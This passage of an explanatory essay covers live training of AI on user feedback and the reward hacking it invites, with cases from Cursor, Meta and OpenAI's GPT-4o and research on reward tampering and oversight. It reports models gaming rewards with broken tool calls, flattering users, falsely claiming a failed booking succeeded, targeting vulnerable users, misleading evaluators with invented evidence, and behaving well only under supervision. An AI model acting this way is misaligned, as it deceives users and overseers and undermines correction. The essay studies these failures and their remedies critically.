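Tests with real people are too rare. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review that found researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024 on anyone but themselves. In the paper's own study, the eight participants often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar rewards in the game. Simulated raters do not do this, so a method that works with them may fail with a person.

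### Short behaviours and long-run goals

Live reward works well for behaviour that is over quickly and that the trainer can see and judge. Following a ball, doing a backflip and searching a maze for 15 seconds all qualify. The trainer can tell at a glance whether the agent is improving, she can correct it before it settles into a bad habit, and she does not need to be able to write down what she wants or do it herself. (She does need to see what is really happening, and an agent can learn behaviour that misleads her.)

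A long-run goal demands much more of the person giving rewards. She has to know which of today's steps will help later, and score them so that the totals are still correct after thousands of repetitions, even as her standards shift with the agent's progress. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder and is rewarded based on which transcripts of therapy sessions professionals choose over others. Good treatment begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. The professionals would rightly approve of a session in which the patient manages that first minute. But a cured patient stops coming, and the reward stops too, so the therapist that collects the most reward might be one that repeats the one-minute exercise for years.

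## What do live products learn when users' reactions are the reward?

People who use a chatbot or a coding assistant rarely set out to train it, but they constantly react to it by keeping or deleting its work, repeating a question, pressing a thumbs-up or closing the window. A company can turn those reactions into rewards from millions of people at very little cost. But while the trainers in the experiments above knew that they were teaching, a user who deletes a paragraph is only trying to finish a letter, and the company has to guess what the deletion implies about the model.

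### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor is a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how it retrains Composer, a model that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions:

1. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Each cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
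2. The company converts the responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, to catch anything that has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the next cycle begins.

A cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because users' reactions to an old version are little help in finding a new version's mistakes. The Pong agent had the same problem, since all its comparisons came from its clumsy early play. The company chose real users over simulated ones because it can simulate a programmer's computer far more accurately than it can simulate the programmer.

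The company ran an A/B test for Composer 1.5, giving some users the old version and others the new one. With the new version, edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Part of the reward comes from Composer's edits. If the reward counts surviving edits, a rise in them shows that the training worked but not that the code got better, because an edit can also survive when nobody checks it.

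### Missing feedback as a loophole

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The company originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt earns on average

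p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The average reward for an honest attempt is below 0 whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, it is −0.4, so the model does better if the company throws the example away.

A model can learn to make broken calls even if those calls never reach the training procedure. When failures make an honest attempt less likely, everything else the model might do becomes more likely, including a broken call. Many algorithms also compare each reward with the average reward, which can discourage honest attempts on more tasks. If 80% of the attempts that remain in the data succeed, their average reward is 0.6, and an honest attempt's expected reward is lower than that whenever its chance of success, p, is below 0.8. As the hard tasks disappear from the data, the average rises further.

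The company fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. With the numbers above, a broken call now gets a reward of −1, and the average reward for an honest attempt is never lower than that.

The second loophole was harder to close. Composer's reward depended partly on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers do want questions when an instruction is ambiguous, but this reward set no limit on them. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward; they say editing would otherwise have fallen steeply. Another possible repair is to subtract a penalty for each question, though someone would have to choose its size. If the penalty is 0.2, and we ignore the value of the answer, Composer gains by asking only when the expected reward from an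 edit, 2p − 1, is below −0.2, which means p is below 0.4.

Cursor deliberately uses the same arithmetic in Tab, an older feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing Tab. Cursor says the Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, the company trained it to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above a set threshold. For example, if the reward is +2 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, then showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above one in three.

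Cursor reports that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and would have rejected nearly all the suggestions that disappeared. Making no suggestion is a good result in those cases because the programmer hadn't asked for one, but a programmer who gives Composer a task is waiting for the work.

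### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and object when it goes wrong, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. That is true, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want.

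The argument works only for failures that users notice and the company records. A programmer would probably have noticed that a broken tool call left her task undone, but the company was discarding those examples. The company would record a complaint about a hidden security flaw, but the code runs, so the programmer is happy and keeps the edit.

Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are stronger evidence for the argument. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports that the company openly aimed for engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. But with version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic rated the new version better in more than 70% of comparisons, while engagement fell. Emoji use had risen sharply. After the live test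 exposed the problem, the developers changed the training data and the annotators' instructions for later versions.

Testing with real users exposed this hack because engagement was both the goal and what Meta measured. A character that kept people talking in ways that were bad for them would pass the same test.

### Hearts and clicks

Reactions can be used more directly, by training a model to get more of them. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) did this with Meta AI, a general chatbot whose users can put a heart on a reply. They trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict which ones would get a heart, then trained a language model using those predictions as the reward. This loop is slower than Cursor's because the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains.

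Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers compared three versions, with heart-reward weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and gave each at least a million real prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight.

The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so a heart is partly a response to a goodbye. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since few people put a heart on a refusal.

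Clicks have a similar bias. *PushGen* (2025), a paper on writing phone notifications for videos, notes that the names of pop idols and specific numbers attract clicks, so training for clicks could lead a model to add names and numbers that the video doesn't support. The developers therefore refrained from using reinforcement learning.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of a product that became too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to agree and please sycophancy.

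OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

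A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 0.7.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **1.00** | 0.80 |
| 20% | **0.84** | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.76 | **0.77** |

The reply that earns the most reward changes when the thumbs signal has somewhere between 20% and 30% of the weight, even though the main signal still favours honesty and has most of the weight. OpenAI did not specify in its explanation how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, so outside readers cannot tell how much of it the thumbs signal caused.

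OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before release. Its offline tests, run without real users, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the failure because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which missed much of what the new reward missed. After the release, OpenAI took two days to conclude from early usage, user feedback and other internal signals that something was wrong. Real users helped to expose the failure, as Jackson and colleagues would expect, but people at OpenAI had to interpret the evidence and overrule the favourable numbers.

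OpenAI restored the previous version and promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to invite some users to try new versions early and to revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. It made these promises within days of the failure, so they are not evidence that the changes worked.

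### People prefer the answer that takes their side

OpenAI's account leaves open whether the users who liked the update were unusual. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) suggests that they weren't. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models did so far more often, by an average of 48 percentage points going by the labels on the paper's chart. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

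They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

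Across the experiments, participants also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model for similar questions. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings would therefore have favored the sycophantic replies, even though they left people less willing to make peace.

The researchers trained no model on these ratings, so the study shows which way such a reward would push, and OpenAI's experience shows that a push of this kind can matter in practice. All the participants were in the United States, and the study measured what they intended to do, not what they did. It also compared support with disapproval, without a neutral reply in between. (The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support.)

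### Users a model can exploit

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had warned in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) about training on users' reactions. They took a small language model already trained to behave safely and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say it had booked the flight. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded encouragement, and within a few rounds of retraining the model learned to encourage them.

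At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share of such users in the therapy setting to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving the others proper advice. Among 1,000 users, harmful replies earn more reward from those 20 and lose no reward from the other 980, who are the most likely to complain but never see them. Sensible feedback from the majority therefore does not protect the minority if the model can tell the two groups apart.

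The usual remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem anyway. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model then stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

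The experiment shows what happens when a model is trained on exploitable feedback, but not how much real feedback is exploitable, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. Nobody seems to have repeated it with real users, which Williams and colleagues point out would be costly and ethically difficult. The closest evidence comes from Meta's two papers, which describe much milder hacks, such as affectionate goodbyes and too many emoji. But the developers found those hacks by looking at averages and samples of replies, which might not reveal a fault that affects 2% of users.

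### What a single number discards

A user who writes "you should have checked the file first" describes the mistake and how to avoid it, but a reward of −1 records only that something was wrong. If the answer was 200 tokens long, the −1 applies to every token, including the ones that were fine.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, try to keep both parts of the message. Their system trains a personal assistant while people use it, and a separate language model acts as a judge that reads each user's next message. It produces two signals:

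- The evaluative signal is a score of +1, −1 or 0 for the previous answer, which the judge settles by majority over several votes.
- The directive signal is a short hint, such as "check the file first", which the judge writes only if the message contains a useful correction.

To use a hint, the system adds it to the original request and computes how likely the same assistant model would then have been to produce each token of its answer. How strongly training raises or lowers a token's probability depends on the difference between its log-probabilities with and without the hint. If the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20, the difference is ln 0.20 − ln 0.10 ≈ 0.69, so training makes the token more likely. A drop from 0.20 to 0.10 would make training discourage the token equally strongly. The system keeps these differences between −1 and 1 to limit the damage from a bad hint.

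The researchers tested this with a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher. They counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five trials. It includes Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that help an assistant remember a user's preferences without retraining it.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
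|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The directive signal was slow on its own because many messages contain no correction. "Thanks, looks good," for example, is clear praise but offers no hint. Combining the two signals worked best, but for a single user it barely beat the systems that just remember the user's preferences. The preferences were also very simple. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases. It is hard to know how well the method would handle a preference that a user cannot put into words.

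Hints give the assistant more information about how to satisfy the user, but they don't change whose satisfaction counts.

### Satisfaction now, among those who react

Users' reactions specify the fairly narrow objective of producing whatever is most likely to please the people who react, at the moment they react. This can be close to what everyone wants from a code suggestion, because the programmer sees the result at once and knows what she was trying to write, but it is much further from what everyone wants from marriage advice.

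Waiting longer before scoring is a natural remedy, but it may still reward flattery. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks, so that users judge finished work instead of a single edit, and OpenAI promised to favour long-term satisfaction. But the obvious long-term measure for a company is whether people come back, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to come back to the model that flattered them. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. That is a good reason to think that hearts predict a product's popularity, but a popular product can still give bad advice.

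*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) takes a more promising approach by predicting several kinds of user behaviour over several periods instead of a single reaction. If hearts rise while some other behaviour gets worse, the developers can notice and penalise that behaviour. They still have to decide which behaviours are good, and they can include only the ones they record.

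Users who never react also have little influence on the reward. Only about 0.1% of replies in Han and colleagues' data had a heart, and the reward model learned to treat all the rest as replies without one, whether the reader was delighted, bored or had already left. If 5 users in 100 give hearts and enjoy gushing replies, while the other 95 find them tiresome and never react, gushing replies will earn more reward. But counting silence as rejection can be wrong too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if she has stepped away.

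People who never use the product contribute nothing to the reward, even when its replies concern them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the quarrel did not rate the replies, and the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view. A user's feedback may also leave out the behavior that affects her. In Wang and colleagues' test, a student wants help producing homework that doesn't look AI-written, and the model learns to provide it. The teaching assistant then uses the same model to grade that homework, but her feedback covers only whether the grading comments are detailed enough.

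## When does live supervision reward misleading the supervisor?

A trainer who wants a tidy room can reward only what she believes about the room. The room affects what she observes, her observation affects her judgement, and a device records her judgement as a number. The cleaning robot from the first section could raise that number at any of these points:

- It can change the room, by tidying it.
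- It can change what she observes, by pushing the clutter behind the sofa or taping a photograph over the lens.
- It can change how she judges what she sees, by assuring her that the heap in the corner belongs there, or by flattering her.
- It can change the recorded number, by pressing her button itself or editing the file that stores her scores.

The owner wants only the first of these, but the learning algorithm receives the same kind of number in all four cases. Covering the lens and editing the file are reward tampering. Hiding the clutter is not, because it leaves the equipment alone, but it can raise the reward just as much.

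In 2017 OpenAI used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to grasp the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) mentions this as an early case of evaluators misreading what they saw. People preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the ball, and training made such clips more common, so the behaviour required no intention to deceive.

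The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning treats the agent as separate from its environment, which obscures part of this problem. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) instead models an agent that is part of its environment, so its actions can change its own reward function or even its policy.

### When the recorded number is false

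The simplest case to formalise is a faulty connection between the true reward and the reward the agent observes. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the observed reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The true reward for standing there may be 0, but the robot observes a 1.

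A clever robot might be expected to work out that the 1 is false, but it cannot do so from the rewards alone. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.8 per step in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. In one possible world these rewards are honest. In a mirror-image world the true rewards are 0 and 0.2, and corruption turns them into the same 1 and 0.8. This is the true reward the robot would earn in 100 steps:

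| Where the robot stays | Honest world | Mirror-image world |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | 100 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 20 |

Each row adds up to 100, as would any mixture of the two, so whatever the robot gains in one world by changing its behaviour, it loses in the other. It cannot tell from its observations which world it is in.

Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove a lower bound on regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knows which world it is in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

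The theorem is less bleak than it sounds because it assumes that every kind of corruption is possible, which no robot designer believes. But ruling out some kinds of corruption may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with many good states and at most two corrupt ones, in which an agent does almost as badly as possible even though it treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. This happens because the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing ever contradicts the false reward.

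The robot could therefore go to the kitchen and ask a person there whether standing in the shower is a good idea. If at most q states produce false reports, the majority of reports about the shower from more than 2q different states will be correct. With one faulty state, three reports are enough. A single report also suffices if it comes from a state the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory. These methods work if a faulty sensor garbles only what the robot hears in the shower, but not if the person is wrong about showers wherever the robot asks her.

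Everitt and colleagues also consider a quantilising agent, which picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. If good states are plentiful, the agent can stay in whichever state it picks, and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. The agent gives up the best state but will probably avoid corrupt ones such as the shower. This works well when false rewards are rare. If the trainer is easy to fool, however, most of the high-scoring states may only look good, and picking at random among them would offer little protection.

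### When the agent can steer the answer

A different problem arises if the agent is still learning what its goal is. A live trainer's corrections tell the agent what to aim for, and if the agent can influence those corrections, it may do better by steering them towards an easier goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking rewards come more easily. How much the child can steer depends on what the parents would say:

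- If both parents would give the same answer, asking either of them simply reveals a fact. The learning process is uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends only on the environment and not on what the learner does.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable, since no choice changes the goal on average, but the child can still influence it, because the other parent might have answered differently.
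- If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses the career by choosing the parent.

Rigging can lower the child's reward whichever career is right. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point in either case. The child still asks her to get the more convenient goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet with the career held fixed, as either banker or doctor, the child would have scored one point more by asking the father.

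An agent may also avoid learning what its supervisor wants. Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents in a grid with money in one direction, a stethoscope in another, and a parent on each side. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". An agent that had asked neither parent treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the money and expected 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, but it could have earned 0.9 by going straight for the stethoscope.

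An agent can still gain by interfering with an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

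Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy, or if nobody had ever switched it on. The agent then gains nothing by influencing what people actually say. But someone has to define and estimate that hypothetical answer, and the trainer can no longer change her mind about the goal. Losing that ability is a serious drawback for live supervision, whose main attraction is that the trainer can correct the agent as it learns. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

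### When the trainer sees only part of the work

The reward can be misleading even if the recording device is accurate and the trainer's values never change. Lang and colleagues study a trainer who compares two attempts at a task but sees only a partial record of each, such as a log. She forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the attempt she believes was better. The standard algorithm assumes she saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent return, the return she expects given what she observed.

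The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimation error is larger and the apparent return is higher.
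- Overjustification means that the average underestimation error is smaller but the true return is lower.

If the policy that looks best to the supervisor is not actually the best, Lang and colleagues prove that it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

In their examples, an assistant installs software while the user reads a log. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −4, a failure with the message suppressed −6 (because the user does not know that anything needs fixing), and no attempt 0. Reporting errors is then worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1 on average, while hiding them is worth (6 − 6)/2 = 0.

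A hidden failure leaves an empty log. If the user thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, and otherwise assumes that the assistant made no attempt, she rates an empty log at −1.2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (6 − 1.2)/2 = 2.4, so training favours this behaviour, which is a form of deceptive inflation. A user who put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds would prevent this, because reporting errors would look better to her.

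But suspicion can also leave the user worse off. Suppose another program reliably installs without printing anything, which is worth 6 to the user. The assistant can choose to print a very long log, which wastes her time and reduces the value to 4. If she thinks silence means success only half the time, she rates silence at 3 and the log at 4, so the assistant learns to print the log. This is overjustification, since she is better informed but worse off. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

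If the supervisor trusted the assistant more, they would give a higher rating when no output appeared, but the assistant could then skip the installation and get the same rating. If real attempts occasionally failed and printed an error, skipping would earn a higher average rating than trying.

### Did training make language models more convincing?

These proofs describe what behaviour the reward favours, not whether ordinary training produces it. The best-known experiment on that question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

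Wen and colleagues computed the reward without using the correct answers. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

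People then evaluated the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students with experience in the language, had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The rewards came from frozen reward models and a programmed check, so this was not live supervision, but the study did measure how training the models affected people's beliefs.

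| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, readers would have made fewer mistakes by tossing a coin.

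After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used selective quotations or convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

Wen and colleagues checked other explanations for the increase in evaluators' mistakes. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes, depending on the setting, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause. When the researchers based the reward on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

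In 2026, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the results. They say the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims.

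The test with correct answers suggests that something was wrong with the other rewards, but it cannot show whether the fault lay in human judgement or in the code, so it is not enough to defend the original interpretation. The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, though one failed replication leaves the question open for the other settings. In a version of the critique on LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. It remains uncertain how strongly models respond to those incentives.

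Detecting such behaviour may also be hard. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. If bugs shaped how those models behaved, this result needs repeating too.

### When nobody is watching

A supervisor who is sometimes away creates a similar incentive. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Leike and others published in 2017, includes one called Absent Supervisor. The agent has to reach a goal, and the shortest path crosses a penalty square. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses points for crossing the square only when one is. The test also keeps a hidden score, which the agent never receives and which subtracts the penalty in both cases.

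Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 42 points by the short path and 40 by the long one, that the penalty is 30, and that the supervisor is present half the time.

| Policy | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the short path | 27 | 12 |
| Always takes the long path | 40 | 40 |
| Takes the long path only under supervision | **41** | 26 |

The highest reward goes to the agent that behaves well only under supervision.

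*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) tried a text version of this test on language models. Four models with no training on the task took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for example, had an average reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. This is weak evidence about whether the models would exploit a supervisor's absence, because their prompts did not mention the goal, the penalty or what the supervisor was for.

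The same problem affects a gridworld in which the agent can water tomatoes or make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini received a reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of only 3.4, which is consistent with tampering. However, the model had not been told what the task was.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models directly on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored close to the minimum and showed no such gap between reward and hidden score. After training, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model had a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its training had not finished.

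Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to poor exploration, because the models find the short path immediately and never discover the safe one. Encouraging exploration merely delayed this result, and a longer memory made no difference. This explanation fits the 7-billion-parameter model, whose scores resemble those of the policy that always takes the short path. But if the real penalties resemble the invented ones above, the larger model's scores are closer to those of the policy that takes the long path only under supervision. Better exploration would not eliminate that behaviour, because that policy earns the most reward.

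### What the proposed remedies give up

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, separates the action the agent takes from the action the trainer judges. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks the trainer to judge the other, and training changes the probability of only the judged action.

Suppose the agent can either work, which an honest trainer scores at 1, or tamper, which she scores at 0. Tampering makes the device record a 10 for whatever action she is judging at that moment. With an ordinary reward, tampering earns 10 and working earns 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers 10% of the time, the average recorded scores are

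- for working, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9
- for tampering, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.0

Tampering adds the same amount to both scores, so working keeps its lead and becomes more common.

Decoupling requires the trainer to judge actions whose results she will not see, so an action that unexpectedly turns out well gets no credit for it. The method also relies on tampering raising all scores equally. If the altered device recorded a 10 only when she was judging tampering, and a 0 when she was judging work, the averages would be 1.0 for tampering and 0.9 for working, and tampering would become more common. Decoupling also doesn't correct the trainer's honest mistakes. If she wrongly believes that the space behind the sofa is a storage area, she will approve of pushing clutter into it, whichever action the robot has just taken.

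Researchers at Google DeepMind published MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) in 2025 to address plans that take several steps. In ordinary training with γ = 0.9, turning the camera to the wall is worth 9 if it earns nothing now but leads to a score of 10 at the next step. Picking up a toy, which earns 1 now and leads to a score of 2, is worth only 2.8.

Under MONA, the only reward for each step is the overseer's approval of that step, which she bases on how useful she expects it to be in the long run. She sees no use in turning the camera, so she gives it 0, and she gives the toy 1. Turning the camera would lead to a high score later, but that score isn't added to the reward for turning it. This is partly a return to TAMER, which also ignored future scores.

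A drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn a good plan unless the overseer recognises the value of its steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning could discover by trial and error that a strange move wins a game twenty moves later, but an agent trained with MONA would learn to make the move only if the overseer saw the point of it. MONA also doesn't prevent the agent from learning to mislead the overseer in a single step, because a sentence that fools the overseer earns approval immediately.

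Evaluators could instead get more information, for example from a second camera, better tests or more time. This deals directly with the cause of the problem, but the long installation log shows that providing information has drawbacks, and the people in Wen and colleagues' study made many mistakes even with the whole passage or a working program in front of them. Lang and colleagues mention a compromise, which is to combine a few resource-intensive evaluations based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information. Letting the evaluator question the agent about what she cannot see would also help, but nobody knows how to ensure that the answers reflect what the agent has learned.

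An algorithm can also account for what the evaluator doesn't know. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of the software examples with a simulated user. The standard algorithm failed in all four. An algorithm given the user's exact beliefs after seeing each log found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal how the user would value the two cases separately. With real people, the algorithm would have to estimate their beliefs, which vary between people and don't cover every detail of what a computer is doing.

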